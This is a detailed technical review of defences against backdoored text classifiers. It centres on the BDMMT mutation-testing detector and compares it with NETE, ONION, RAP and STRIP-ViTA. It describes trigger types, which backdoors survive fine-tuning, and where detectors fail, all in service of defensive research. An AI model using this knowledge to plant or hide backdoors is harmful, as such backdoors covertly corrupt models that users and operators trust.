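NETE does well on poetry and sentence structure and poorly on the crude word triggers that ONION was built to find, which reverses the usual order of difficulty. It still beat ONION in all 21 comparisons. Simple log probability is a harder test of whether the altered copies are worth using. They improved on it by 0.03 to 0.07 for inserted words and sentences, and by 0.14 to 0.34 for formal style and lyrics.

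About 50 copies were enough, and larger language models hardly helped. Running time rises with the length of the text, which Peng and colleagues call a problem for real-time use. They also tested the detector against attacks on models that write text, where its area under the curve ranged from 0.72 to 0.99.

A working detector also needs a threshold. Peng and colleagues set theirs using 200 samples with known word triggers, then applied it to other kinds of trigger. The detector scored 0.60 for sentences, 0.86 for sentence structure and 0.84 for style. The average was 0.77, against 0.76 for ONION, so most of its advantage over ONION disappeared. They argue that using samples from a known attack does not break the rule against extra data, but a defender still has to obtain or make such samples.

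A more basic limit is that NETE never runs the classifier. It measures how unusual a text is, which does not show whether this particular model has a backdoor that responds to it. A sincere poem would often raise the same alarm as a poem used as a trigger. For the same reason, NETE should rarely detect a trigger rule built from common words, although the main tests did not include one.

### Access requirements

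| Method | Data the defender needs | Access to the classifier | Work per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BKI | The poisoned training data | Internal states | None at run time |
| STRIP-ViTA | Clean samples | Output probabilities | 101 classifications |
| ONION | Clean samples to set the threshold | Label only | One perplexity calculation per word, plus one |
| RAP | Clean samples of the protected class | Weights for preparation, then output probabilities | At most 2 classifications |
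| ParaFuzz | Clean samples of the attacked and target classes | Labels, and probably weights for preparation | 1 paraphrase and 2 classifications |
| NETE | None for the score; 200 backdoor samples for the published threshold | None | About 50 altered copies and 51 probability calculations |

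## 2023: how BDMMT detects backdoored text

A defender who mutates a suspect model must decide how small a change in the prediction is suspicious. This is hard if she has never seen the trigger, because she has no examples of inputs that contain it. In January 2023, Wei and colleagues at Xi'an Jiaotong University proposed that she create examples by planting her own backdoor in the model, with a trigger she knows. She observes how inputs with this trigger respond to mutation, then trains a small network, the detector, to recognise the same response in inputs that carry the attacker's trigger. A journal version of the paper followed in 2024.

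### The algorithm

The defender carries out steps 1 to 5 once for each suspect model, and step 6 for every incoming text.

1. Collect clean, labelled text for the task. Put a custom trigger into some texts from outside the target class and relabel them as the target class. Do this separately with a character, a word and a sentence trigger.
2. Train the suspect model further on the clean text and the custom backdoor samples, starting afresh from the suspect model for each trigger. This gives three retrained models.
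3. Make 100 mutants of each retrained model. The operators are neuron switch at a mutation rate of 0.03 for the character model, neuron activation inverse at 0.05 for the word model and neuron effect block at 0.05 for the sentence model.
4. Run clean samples and custom backdoor samples through each retrained model and its mutants, and record how far each prediction moves. Keep only clean samples that the retrained model classifies correctly and backdoor samples that it assigns to the target class.
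5. Train the detector on these records from all three models. It has three fully connected layers and outputs a number between 0 and 1.
6. Run each new text through all three retrained models and their mutants. If the detector judges any of the three resulting records to come from a backdoor sample, remove the text. Otherwise pass it to the suspect model.

The defender checks incoming texts with the retrained models and their mutants, so the detector always works with the mutants it was trained on. The suspect model is never mutated, and the defender uses it only to classify texts that pass the check.

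BDMMT uses a separate system for style triggers, with one retrained model. The custom trigger is a poetic style. The system creates 100 mutants with the neuron effect block operator at a rate of 0.03, and its detector classifies one record per text. Wei and colleagues chose all these operators and rates in preliminary tests.

### The prediction change vector

The record in step 4 is the prediction change vector. For an input *x*, a model *m* and a mutant *m′*, the prediction change is

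$$pc(x, m, m') = |prob(x, m) - prob(x, m')|$$

and the vector lists the changes for all *N* mutants:

$$PCV(x, m) = \left(pc(x, m, m'_1),\; \dots,\; pc(x, m, m'_N)\right)$$

The table shows an invented example with five mutants. The retrained model labels both reviews "positive", but the second is a negative review with a trigger.

| | Retrained model | Mutant 1 | Mutant 2 | Mutant 3 | Mutant 4 | Mutant 5 |
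|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean review, probability of "positive" | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Change | | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Triggered review, probability of "positive" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Change | | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The clean review's vector is (0.05, 0.02, 0.32, 0.03, 0.51), which sums to 0.93, while the triggered review's vector sums to 0.04. Only mutant 5 changes the clean review's label, so the review's label change rate is 20 per cent. The vector also includes the large shift in mutant 3, which doesn't affect the label change rate because the probability stays above 0.5.

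The formula discards the direction of each change, so a clean text that moves toward the target class produces the same entry as one that moves away from it by the same amount. This may lose useful information, since Li, Chen and colleagues found that clean images in a backdoored classifier tend to drift toward the target class.

Wei and colleagues also do not specify which class *prob* refers to. With two classes, this makes no difference, because the two probabilities add up to one and so change by the same amount. But it matters for AG News, a collection of news stories on four topics. Suppose the target class is sport, and a mutant lowers a clean story's probability of "world" from 0.95 to 0.40, with nearly all of the difference going to "business". The change is 0.55 for the predicted class but might be only 0.01 for the target class, and such a small change would make the clean story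 look like a backdoor sample. Anyone who reimplements the method has to guess which class to use, and the natural choice is the one that the retrained model predicts.

### A learned detector instead of a threshold

Wei and colleagues argue that relying on a single threshold for the label change rate, as Wang and colleagues did, uses very little of the available information, and that the choice of threshold can bias the results.

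Suppose another invented review contains a trigger, and mutant 5 happens to disable the backdoor. The review's true sentiment is negative, so its probability of "positive" falls from 0.99 to 0.07 in that mutant and hardly changes in the others. Its vector is (0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.01, 0.92), which sums to 0.94. No threshold on the sum can usefully separate this review from the clean one, whose sum is 0.93. A detector that uses all five entries could learn that one large change among tiny ones is typical of a backdoor sample. It could also learn to ignore mutant 5, since the fifth entry always comes from that mutant.

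The design makes this last kind of learning difficult. All three retrained models share one detector, but each has its own 100 mutants, so the fifth number the detector receives comes from a different mutant for each model. The detector receives only the 100 numbers, with no label for the model that produced them, so it can ignore the fifth number only if that works reasonably well for all three sets. Training one detector per model would avoid the problem, but Wei and colleagues do not compare the two designs.

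Wei and colleagues do not compare the learned detector with a threshold either, though their evidence suggests a threshold might do well. They took 100 clean and 100 backdoor samples from the IMDB film reviews to show that backdoor samples resist mutation in text as they do in images. They made 100 mutants of the backdoored model with neuron activation inverse and added up each sample's 100 prediction changes. The sums were much higher for the clean samples, and they remark that even a simple threshold could tell the groups apart.

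This supports the basic idea, but the test is small, with one dataset and one operator. It also covers only one backdoor, so it doesn't show whether a detector trained on one backdoor recognises another.

### What the mutations change in BERT

The mutation operators change only the linear units in BERT's 12 encoder layers. A linear unit multiplies its input by a table of weights, and each number it puts out counts as one neuron. Every encoder layer has four linear units of 768 neurons for attention, the calculation that passes information between tokens. Two more units process each token separately, one with 3,072 neurons and one with 768. The total is

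$$12 \times (4 \times 768 + 3{,}072 + 768) = 82{,}944$$

A mutation rate of 0.05 therefore changes about 4,150 neurons, and a rate of 0.03 changes about 2,490. The same linear unit processes every token, so changing one neuron affects the whole text. The 0.05 rate is ten times the rate Wang and colleagues used on GoogLeNet, as expected for a detector of backdoor samples.

Only the units with 3,072 neurons feed an activation function. For the other neurons, activation inverse simply reverses the sign of the output.

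Wei and colleagues do not mutate BERT's embeddings or its classification module, so a trigger's embedding enters the encoder unchanged in every mutant. If an attacker had hidden part of the backdoor in a rare word's embedding, no mutation would alter that part.

The BDMMT paper describes no accuracy check on the mutants, although Wang and colleagues kept only mutants whose accuracy stayed close to the original model's. With thousands of neurons changed, some mutants may classify badly. The learned detector can give those mutants little weight, but three models share one detector, which limits how well it can do this for each model.

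### How much data the defender needs

BDMMT works "without training data" only in the sense that it doesn't need the data used to train the suspect model. The defender still needs other text for the same task. Wei and colleagues describe this as a small set of clean samples, but their experiments provide much more. They use 70 per cent of each dataset's training set to train the suspect model and give the defender the other 30 per cent, along with the whole validation set. The table shows the resulting numbers of texts.

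| Dataset | Triggers tested | Suspect model | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Character, word, sentence | 17,500 | 32,500 |
| Yelp reviews | Character, word, sentence | 392,000 | 206,000 |
| AG News | Character, word, sentence | 62,524 | 65,076 |
| SST-2 film reviews | Style | 4,844 | 4,769 |
| Hate speech | Style | 4,952 | 5,122 |
| AG News, smaller version | Style | 11,274 | 17,432 |

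In four of the six cases, the defender has more text than the people who built the suspect model. The method uses less text than these figures suggest, because the defender reserves some of hers for testing the retrained models and the detector. On IMDB, she sets aside 7,500 reviews for retraining. Wei and colleagues report no experiments with smaller amounts, so it is unclear how small the retraining set could be.

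The text also needs correct labels, both for retraining and for selecting the clean samples the model classifies correctly. In the experiments, this text comes from the same dataset as the suspect model's training text, so the two match in subject and style. A real defender's text may match less closely.

A defender with this much labelled text could often avoid using the suspect model. With 32,500 film reviews, she could fine-tune a copy of BERT from a source she trusts, using nearly twice as many reviews as the suspect model was trained on. This would take one training run, whereas BDMMT takes three and then requires a check on every input. BDMMT makes more sense when the downloaded model is much better than any she could train herself, for example because its makers had far more data. She would then probably have only a small dataset, and the published experiments do not cover that case.

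Wei and colleagues suggest that the defender can collect clean text while the model is in use, but this text may contain the attacker's trigger. If human annotators give such texts their true labels, the retraining will teach the model to ignore the trigger. If the defender copies the suspect model's labels instead, the detector may learn to treat the attacker's samples as clean.

### Knowing the target class

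The defender needs a target class for her custom backdoor, and Wei and colleagues assume she knows which class the attacker targets. They reason that an attacker on a given task has a specific class in mind. This is plausible for a spam filter but less so for AG News, where an attacker could have reason to pick any of the four topics.

They argue that a defender who doesn't know the class can apply the same strategy to every class. For AG News this would mean 12 retrained models and 1,200 mutants. It would also raise more false alarms, because the detector would judge 12 vectors per text and remove the text if any one of them tested positive. If each vector gave a false alarm for 2 per cent of clean texts, and these errors were independent, the detector would wrongly remove 5.9 per cent of clean texts with three vectors and 21.5 per cent with 12. In practice many of the errors would probably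 fall on the same texts, which would lower both figures.

The defender can avoid most of this by running the suspect model first. The suspect model always puts a successful backdoor sample in the target class, so if it labels a story "business", the defender only needs to check the story with the three retrained models that have "business" as their custom target. The number of vectors per text stays at three, although she still has to build all 12 models. If she knows the target class, she can skip checking any text that the suspect model puts in another class. Wei and colleagues run the detector before the suspect model and do not discuss this shortcut.

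Their experiments use the same target class for both backdoors, so they do not test what happens when the defender guesses wrong.

### Does the custom backdoor resemble the attacker's?

The detector learns only from custom backdoor samples, so it will recognise the attacker's samples only if they respond to mutation in a similar way. Wei and colleagues assume that similar triggers create similar backdoors and involve similar neurons, and that backdoors at the same level resemble each other most. They therefore retrain the model at all three levels.

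The table shows the triggers they used on IMDB for the first three levels and on the style datasets for the fourth.

| Level | Attacker's trigger | Custom trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Five look-alike letters at the front | Three look-alike letters in the middle |
| Word | A sentence with "movie", "dinner" and "computer" | A sentence with "friends", "cinema" and "weekend" |
| Sentence | Text from an LSTM language model that keeps the 50 best continuations as it writes | Text from the same kind of model, keeping 30 |
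| Style | Bible, lyrics, Shakespeare or tweets | Poetry |

The BDMMT paper describes the custom triggers as random choices with no correlation to the attacker's, but several pairs are similar. BERT reads every look-alike letter as part of an unknown token, so the two character triggers differ mainly in position and number. In the published IMDB examples, both word-trigger sentences open with "I have watched this movie", and "movie" is one of the attacker's three trigger words. On Yelp, both open with "I have tried this place", and "place" is also one of the attacker's words.

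So the detector might instead succeed because the attacker's trigger activates the custom backdoor. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) found this effect in image classifiers, where one type of trigger activated another type's backdoor 93.66 per cent of the time.

This kind of activation would still catch the attacker's samples, but it would help less against triggers that looked different. It could also cause false alarms on harmless text that resembles the custom trigger, even if the suspect model had no backdoor. Researchers could check for it by planting the custom backdoor in a clean model and running the attacker's samples through that model. If the detector still flagged them, the attacker's backdoor could not be the reason. Wei and colleagues do not report this control.

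Later work on language models that write text gives the original assumption some support. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, trained pairs of backdoors into the same model, all meant to make it comply with harmful requests. For each trigger *t* they measured the average shift in the model's internal activations *h* at layer ℓ over 50 prompts:

$$TAC_\ell(t) = \text{average of } \left[h_\ell(x \oplus t) - h_\ell(x)\right]$$

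They then compared the directions of the two shifts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as biblical and Shakespearean style, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a style. Wei and colleagues had expected triggers of the same type to be more similar. However, Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that some of the similarity may arise because backdoors with the same aim produce similar answers. They also did not mutate the models, and backdoors that shift the activations in the same direction may not be equally hard to disrupt.

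Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) report in *BackFlush* that a backdoored language model starts with a lower loss on a new, synthetic backdoor than a clean model does. They think the backdoored model has already learned a path from triggers to malicious output, which the new trigger can use. If this also holds for BERT, a defender should find it easier to plant a custom backdoor in a backdoored model than in a clean one.

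The similarity of two triggers may matter less than the similarity of their effects on the model. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in language models, each with three unusual words as its trigger, and then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, as did removing the backdoors that changed the text to capitals or lower case. But the two backdoors that printed a fixed sentence survived the removal of all the other types. All eight triggers had the same form, so form alone did not determine which backdoors shared a mechanism. This is encouraging for BDMMT when the defender knows the target class, because both backdoors then have the same effect, but less so when she guesses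 the wrong class.

### Does retraining weaken the attacker's backdoor?

If retraining erases the attacker's backdoor, the trigger may have no effect on the retrained models and their mutants. Samples containing the trigger would then look clean to the detector but still fool the suspect model.

Wei and colleagues did not measure how well the attacker's backdoor works after retraining. They considered success rates unnecessary because they tested the detector only on samples whose attack succeeded. But those attacks succeeded on the suspect model, and some of their triggers may no longer work on the retrained models. The detector caught most of the attacker's samples in most tests, which suggests that the backdoor usually survived. The same result could arise if the attacker's trigger activated the custom backdoor.

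Training on clean text can weaken some backdoors much more than others. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in three language models and then fine-tuned the models on clean film-review data. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent before and after fine-tuning.

| Trigger | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 90.2 → 1.6 | 88.4 → 78.6 | 98.0 → 86.0 |
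| Phrase | 96.6 → 22.8 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 84.7 |
| Paragraph | 100 → 100 | 94.5 → 92.3 | 100 → 98.0 |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated the word trigger in Mistral but left most of the other backdoors nearly intact. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) found that as few as 500 training steps could remove a backdoor. But when Bouger and colleagues trained their models on ordinary text for 20 large steps as a control, all the backdoors survived.

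The custom backdoor could also interfere with the attacker's. Lin and colleagues took a Qwen model that already had a backdoor, added two known triggers, and trained it to answer them with a fixed phrase. The model then began to give that phrase in response to the attacker's trigger too, though not every time. *P2P* (2025) uses such interference as a defence, by attaching new labels to a harmless trigger so that it suppresses the attacker's trigger. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, image triggers became less effective after the model learned more of them.

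This interference does little harm to BDMMT if the defender has identified the right target class. The model would still assign the attacker's samples to that class, and the two backdoors might become more alike. If she has the wrong class, the custom backdoor could move the model's predictions for the attacker's samples away from their target class and make them less stable, so the detector might classify those samples as clean text.

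Two backdoors can also share a model without much interference. After Iwahana and colleagues added their own backdoor, the unknown one still had a high success rate. In *Backdoor4Good* (2026), most of the language models tested kept several triggers working at once, but in Gemma-2-9B one of the four triggers became much less reliable. These models are many times larger than BERT, so they may have more capacity for separate backdoors. Researchers who planted the attacker's backdoor themselves could easily settle whether the two interfere in BERT by measuring the attacker's success rate before and after retraining.

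### The cost per text

Three retrained models and 300 mutants classify each incoming text before the suspect model does. That makes 303 classifications, compared with 101 for STRIP-ViTA and at most two for RAP. The style system needs another 101, so covering all four levels would take 404.

Wei and colleagues argue that detection adds little delay because the defender builds the system in advance, but they give no timings. If one classification takes 5 milliseconds, 303 take about 1.5 seconds when run one after another. A service that receives 100,000 texts a day would need more than 30 million extra classifications each day. The mutants can run in parallel, which reduces the wait but not the total computation.

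The detector also can't stop early, as Wang and colleagues' sequential test does, because it needs all 100 entries of a vector. It can skip the remaining vectors once one is positive, but this saves no computation on texts that pass, which make up most of the traffic. In the preprint, Wei and colleagues chose 100 mutants from experience, as a compromise between storage and detection. In the abstract of the journal version, they say they selected the most appropriate number.

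Storage is easier to reduce. At four bytes per weight, a full copy of BERT takes about 440 megabytes, so 300 mutants would take about 132 gigabytes. But the chosen operators only swap, reverse or block neurons, so the defender can recreate a mutant from a list of the affected neurons, which takes about 17 kilobytes for 4,150 neurons. The defender could store the three retrained models and 300 such lists, and apply each list while the text passes through the model.

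## 2023 to 2024: what the BDMMT experiments found

In nine main tests on film reviews, Yelp reviews and news stories, BDMMT detected between 89 and 100 per cent of the backdoor samples. It wrongly flagged fewer than 10 per cent of clean samples in eight of the nine. Style triggers were harder to detect, with rates ranging from 21 to 94 per cent. Wei and colleagues ran all these tests themselves, on BERT classifiers in which they had planted both the attacker's backdoor and their own, and published the figures in their 2023 preprint. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they name the same datasets and again compare BDMMT with three rivals. The only new experiment they mention there concerns the number of mutants.

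### Choosing the operators

Wei and colleagues first looked for mutations that work on text. They tried five of DeepMutation's operators on IMDB film reviews, each at mutation rates of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07. For this study they assumed that the defender knows the level of the attacker's trigger, so they added only a custom word backdoor to a suspect model with a word backdoor.

With character triggers, every operator at every rate caught at least 98.8 per cent of the backdoor samples, with a false positive rate below 3 per cent. Results varied much more for word and sentence triggers. Each cell below gives the detection rate and then the false positive rate, in per cent.

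| Operator | Words, 0.03 | Words, 0.05 | Words, 0.07 | Sentences, 0.03 | Sentences, 0.05 | Sentences, 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fuzzing | 26.58 / 1.58 | 26.41 / 2.17 | 35.88 / 1.83 | 88.49 / 1.67 | 89.71 / 1.17 | 91.70 / 0.75 |
| Weight shuffling | 68.94 / 1.17 | 71.10 / 1.42 | 61.46 / 1.00 | 97.75 / 0.42 | 89.88 / 3.25 | 87.89 / 5.42 |
| Neuron effect block | 35.05 / 2.17 | 59.63 / 1.08 | 34.72 / 1.17 | 96.80 / 1.00 | 96.54 / 0.67 | 96.89 / 0.92 |
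| Activation inverse | 85.38 / 2.58 | 96.01 / 3.67 | 93.19 / 3.83 | 79.50 / 3.83 | 84.17 / 11.17 | 83.65 / 12.75 |
| Neuron switch | 58.14 / 1.50 | 56.64 / 2.42 | 36.71 / 1.33 | 96.02 / 1.08 | 96.28 / 2.83 | 96.11 / 1.50 |

At a rate of 0.05, Gaussian fuzzing caught about a quarter of the word samples, while activation inverse caught 96 per cent but was the worst operator for sentences. Wei and colleagues do not explain why. They chose activation inverse at 0.05 for words, neuron effect block at 0.05 for sentences and neuron switch at 0.03 for characters. Weight shuffling at 0.03 had the best single result for sentences, but they rejected it because it did much worse at the two higher rates.

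They also conclude that changing whole neurons usually separates the samples better than changing single weights. The word-level results support this, but at the sentence level activation inverse did worse than Gaussian fuzzing at all three rates. The comparison also isn't quite even, because the preprint does not give the size of the Gaussian noise, and adding noise to 5 per cent of the weights may disturb the model less than reversing 5 per cent of its neurons. As Jin and colleagues found with images, detecting backdoor samples requires fairly strong mutations.

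The threshold may also explain some of the differences. On word triggers, every operator except activation inverse had a false positive rate below 2.5 per cent. A defender who accepted a rate of 5 per cent might have caught many more backdoor samples with the same mutants, but the preprint gives only one threshold for each setting.

Oddly, the detection rate for neuron effect block on words goes from 35 per cent to 60 and back to 35 as the mutation rate rises. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 602 backdoor samples and 1,200 clean ones. With 602 samples, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the choice of test reviews can't explain a jump of 25. The jump could be a real effect of the mutation rate, or the result of the random choice of mutants or the training of the detector. Repeating the experiment with new mutants would settle this, but Wei and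 colleagues report only one result per setting. They also gave the 60 per cent figure as a reason for choosing a mutation rate of 0.05 for sentences.

### When the defender does not know the level

In practice, a defender doesn't know whether the trigger will be a character, a word or a sentence, so the full system checks every text with all three retrained models. The table compares the full system's IMDB results with those from the operator study, again as detection rate and false positive rate in per cent.

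| Attacker's trigger | Level known | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Character | 100.00 / 0.00 | 100.00 / 2.83 |
| Word | 96.01 / 3.67 | 89.37 / 4.25 |
| Sentence | 96.54 / 0.67 | 96.63 / 1.83 |

The false positive rates rise, as expected, because each clean review has three chances to be flagged. The fall in detection of word-level triggers is surprising, because checking two more vectors with the same detector could only add detections. The most likely cause is that the full system uses a single detector trained on all three levels at once. New mutants and a new round of retraining may also have contributed.

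Whatever the cause, the share of word samples that BDMMT missed rose from 4.0 to 10.6 per cent.

### Comparison with three rival detectors

Wei and colleagues compared the full system with STRIP-ViTA, ONION and RAP, which alter the text instead of the model. Each cell gives the detection rate and the false positive rate as percentages.

| Dataset and trigger | STRIP-ViTA | ONION | RAP | BDMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
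| IMDB, character | 87.31 / 5.08 | 78.78 / 10.85 | 0.00 / 5.43 | 100.00 / 2.83 |
| IMDB, word | 6.17 / 5.03 | 95.45 / 18.85 | 5.55 / 5.55 | 89.37 / 4.25 |
| IMDB, sentence | 14.30 / 4.99 | 59.45 / 56.57 | 3.33 / 5.43 | 96.63 / 1.83 |
| Yelp, character | 31.88 / 5.05 | 84.70 / 29.32 | 0.07 / 5.00 | 100.00 / 2.05 |
| Yelp, word | 5.05 / 5.05 | 84.89 / 38.04 | 5.00 / 5.00 | 93.35 / 4.55 |
| Yelp, sentence | 2.49 / 5.06 | 84.22 / 84.46 | 3.25 / 5.00 | 98.01 / 3.65 |
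| AG News, character | 91.22 / 5.11 | 81.52 / 67.83 | 99.93 / 5.04 | 100.00 / 17.70 |
| AG News, word | 5.10 / 5.10 | 75.75 / 37.70 | 5.02 / 5.02 | 91.95 / 9.67 |
| AG News, sentence | 6.31 / 5.09 | 90.65 / 87.78 | 5.04 / 5.04 | 100.00 / 6.52 |

BDMMT has the best combination of the two rates in eight of the nine rows. Its advantage is largest on sentence triggers, where none of the other methods did much better than chance. On the IMDB word triggers, ONION caught more backdoor samples than BDMMT, but it also flagged more than four times as many clean reviews.

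BDMMT performed worse overall than RAP and STRIP-ViTA on character triggers in AG News. It caught every backdoor sample and RAP caught 99.93 per cent, but BDMMT wrongly flagged 17.70 per cent of clean stories, compared with 5.04 per cent for RAP. STRIP-ViTA also scored higher than BDMMT on both combined measures, with an F1 of 0.929 against BDMMT's 0.919.

Wei and colleagues suggest that the false alarms on AG News arise because its stories are much shorter than the reviews, so replacing the same number of letters has a greater effect. This can't be the whole reason, because clean stories contain no replaced letters. Their length could matter only through what the detector learned from the custom backdoor samples. The defender plants a custom character backdoor in every suspect model, whatever the attacker's trigger, so if that backdoor caused the false alarms, they should be about as common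 in all three AG News tests. The rates are 17.70, 9.67 and 6.52 per cent. Short texts might still explain why all three rates are higher than the corresponding rates for IMDB and Yelp, but AG News also differs from those datasets in having four classes and a different task.

A higher threshold might solve much of this problem, since a detector that catches every backdoor sample may still catch most of them when the threshold is raised. The preprint doesn't report how many the detector would then catch.

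Wei and colleagues chose the operators by how well they detected the attacker's samples on IMDB, and a defender has no such samples. AG News and Yelp are therefore fairer tests of the method. The same operators worked at least as well on Yelp, with higher detection rates for word and sentence triggers, so they are not specific to IMDB. But Yelp is also a collection of reviews with the same two classes. Only AG News tested the method on a different task. Detection there stayed above 91 per cent, but the false positive rate was two to six times as high as on IMDB.

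### How reliable are the rivals' figures?

The comparison depends on the three competing methods working as intended, and RAP's results are hard to believe. It caught 99.93 per cent of the samples with character triggers in AG News and none in IMDB. It also did no better than chance on word triggers, even though the word RAP adds in front of a text leaves the trigger intact. Yang and colleagues had reported far better results for RAP, but Yan and colleagues also had trouble with it, so its performance may depend on how a defender prepares it.

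STRIP-ViTA and RAP also have identical detection and false positive rates, to two decimal places, in six of their 18 results. A detector that can't tell the samples apart should have nearly equal rates, but exact matches are unlikely to be this common, and the preprint doesn't comment on them.

STRIP-ViTA's low scores on words are more plausible, because its replacements break up a trigger that needs three words together. ONION's high false positive rates are probably due to its threshold, since they range from 11 to 88 per cent, while those of STRIP-ViTA and RAP stay close to 5 per cent. It would be fairer to compare the detectors at a fixed false positive rate, and *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), which presents a later detector for text classifiers, does this.

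### How hard were the triggers?

For each word backdoor on Yelp and AG News, the preprint lists one complete sentence. If the attacker always inserts that sentence, the classifier may learn the sentence instead of the combination of three words. The test would then be closer to a fixed-sentence attack, which is older and simpler.

The AG News sentences offer some evidence that BDMMT recognises more than its own trigger. The attacker's sentence is about "the latest news and information", and the custom one is about things and situations that change. They share only the words "here" and "and", whereas the two Yelp sentences share their opening. If BDMMT depended on shared wording, detection should be much lower on AG News than on Yelp, but it was 91.95 per cent on AG News and 93.35 per cent on Yelp.

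The sentence triggers are less natural than the preprint suggests. Its example of a custom trigger on IMDB repeats "the acting is very good" several times. The attack is meant to make the classifier label negative reviews as positive, but this praise could also push a clean classifier toward a positive label. Some of these attacks might therefore partly succeed without a backdoor, and running the same texts through a clean model would show how many.

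Li and colleagues also generated sentence triggers with a model based on GPT-2. The BDMMT tests used LSTM generators for both the attack and the defense. Using GPT-2 for one and an LSTM for the other would better show whether the detector can handle text from an unfamiliar source.

### Style triggers

Wei and colleagues chose the mutation operator for the style system by testing Bible-style attacks on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Neuron effect block at 0.03 did best, detecting 92.12 per cent of backdoor samples and wrongly flagging 5.40 per cent of clean ones. Gaussian fuzzing wrongly flagged about 30 per cent of clean samples. Activation inverse, the best operator for word triggers, detected 96.31 per cent of backdoor samples but wrongly flagged about 54 per cent of clean ones.

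Activation inverse gave almost the same figures at all three mutation rates, and weight shuffling at 0.07 came very close to them. These mutants may have been too badly damaged to tell one text from another. If a mutant gives every review a 0.90 probability of being positive, a review that the retrained model rated 0.99 changes by 0.09, and one rated 0.02 changes by 0.88. The size of the change then depends only on the retrained model's prediction, so the detector can do little more than flag every text that this model puts in the target class. With two equally common classes, that would catch nearly all backdoor samples and about half of the clean ones, which is close to the result. Wei and colleagues do not report the mutants' accuracy, so this is a guess.

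The final style results used neuron effect block. Each cell gives the detection rate and the false positive rate in per cent.

| Attacker's style | SST-2 | Hate-speech | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 92.12 / 5.40 | 78.75 / 3.66 | 92.86 / 1.88 |
| Lyrics | 69.59 / 6.26 | 48.41 / 5.69 | 94.40 / 1.60 |
| Shakespeare | 82.57 / 5.47 | 53.26 / 3.91 | 76.30 / 1.58 |
| Tweets | 84.78 / 4.62 | 21.05 / 4.70 | 89.89 / 1.72 |

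These are good results for such a difficult kind of trigger, at least on SST-2 and AG News. BDMMT beat all three other methods in all twelve cases. The other methods' AUC values ranged from 0.474 to 0.612, close to guessing. However, Wei and colleagues had already used one of the twelve results, the Bible result on SST-2, to choose the operator, so it is not an independent test.

According to the preprint's introduction, BDMMT detects more than 69.59 per cent of style samples on SST-2 and more than 76.30 per cent on AG News. These are the lowest results on each dataset. The introduction gives no such figure for Hate-speech, where the lowest result is 21.05 per cent, so it gives a more favourable impression than the full results later in the preprint.

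Wei and colleagues attribute the weak results on Hate-speech to meaningless texts in the dataset, but they don't test this, for example by removing those texts. The comments may also already be so informal that rewriting them as tweets changes little and leaves only a faint trigger. That could explain the tweet result, but not why Shakespearean style was also hard to detect.

The style rewrites are sometimes poor. In the preprint's example, the lyrics and tweet versions of a sentence use the same words. The original dismisses a film as a "valueless" tribute to basketball, and the Bible version drops that word, along with most of the criticism. A classifier without a backdoor might well label the new version positive. If rewriting often changes the meaning this way, some samples counted as successful attacks would get the target label even without the backdoor, and a detector that lets them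 through has made no real mistake.

The F1 scores are hard to compare across datasets because they imply about ten clean samples for every backdoor sample on Hate-speech, but only one or two elsewhere. Hateful comments, the ones an attacker would want to disguise, are probably rare in that dataset. The Bible result on Hate-speech has an F1 of 0.730, but the same detection and false positive rates would give about 0.86 with equal numbers of clean and backdoor samples. The higher proportion of clean samples is closer to real traffic, where triggers would be rarer still. With that proportion, only about 31 per cent of alarms for tweets were real.

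### What one threshold can show

All 144 AUC values in the preprint match the single-threshold formula, (detection rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2. For example, the tweets on Hate-speech give (0.2105 + 1 − 0.0470) / 2, or 0.582, and ONION's character result on AG News gives (0.8152 + 1 − 0.6783) / 2, or 0.568.

The formula can underrate a detector that is set to produce few false positives. A detector that catches 26 per cent of backdoor samples at a 2 per cent false positive rate scores only 0.62, even if it would catch 90 per cent at a 5 per cent false positive rate. For most of these detectors, including BDMMT, the true area under the curve would probably be higher than the score.

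A useless detector can also have a high AUC. Wei and colleagues count only successful attacks, so the suspect model puts every backdoor sample in the target class. A rule that flags everything in that class would catch all of them. If the clean samples were evenly divided among the classes, the rule would wrongly flag half of them on IMDB and a quarter on AG News, giving it AUCs of 0.75 and 0.875. BDMMT's AUC for Shakespearean style on AG News is almost the same as the rule's, at 0.874, but BDMMT flags under 2 per cent of clean stories there, while the rule would flag every story in the target class. The rates of missed backdoor samples and wrongly flagged clean samples are therefore a better basis for comparing detectors than the AUC.

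If the defender checks only texts that the suspect model puts in the target class, the false positive rate within that class matters most. It could be much higher than the overall rate if Li, Chen and colleagues' account of drifting images also holds for text. In the worst case, all the false alarms for character triggers on AG News fell in the target class, and BDMMT would be flagging about 71 per cent of the clean stories in it, assuming the classes were equally common. Wei and colleagues do not break their results down by class.

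### Which samples count

The tests exclude failed attacks, which is reasonable because a text that does not fool the classifier does no harm. They also exclude clean texts that the suspect model misclassified, but this probably doesn't inflate BDMMT's results much. In Wang and colleagues' image experiments, misclassified images changed label more often than correctly classified ones. If text behaves the same way, the excluded clean texts would raise fewer false alarms than those tested.

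The tests include only samples on which the attack succeeded, and the preprint gives no success rates, so readers can't tell how strong the attacks were. A backdoor that works on half of its targets and one that works on nearly all of them would both be represented only by their successful samples. With a weak backdoor, a larger share of those samples may be texts that the model would have misclassified anyway.

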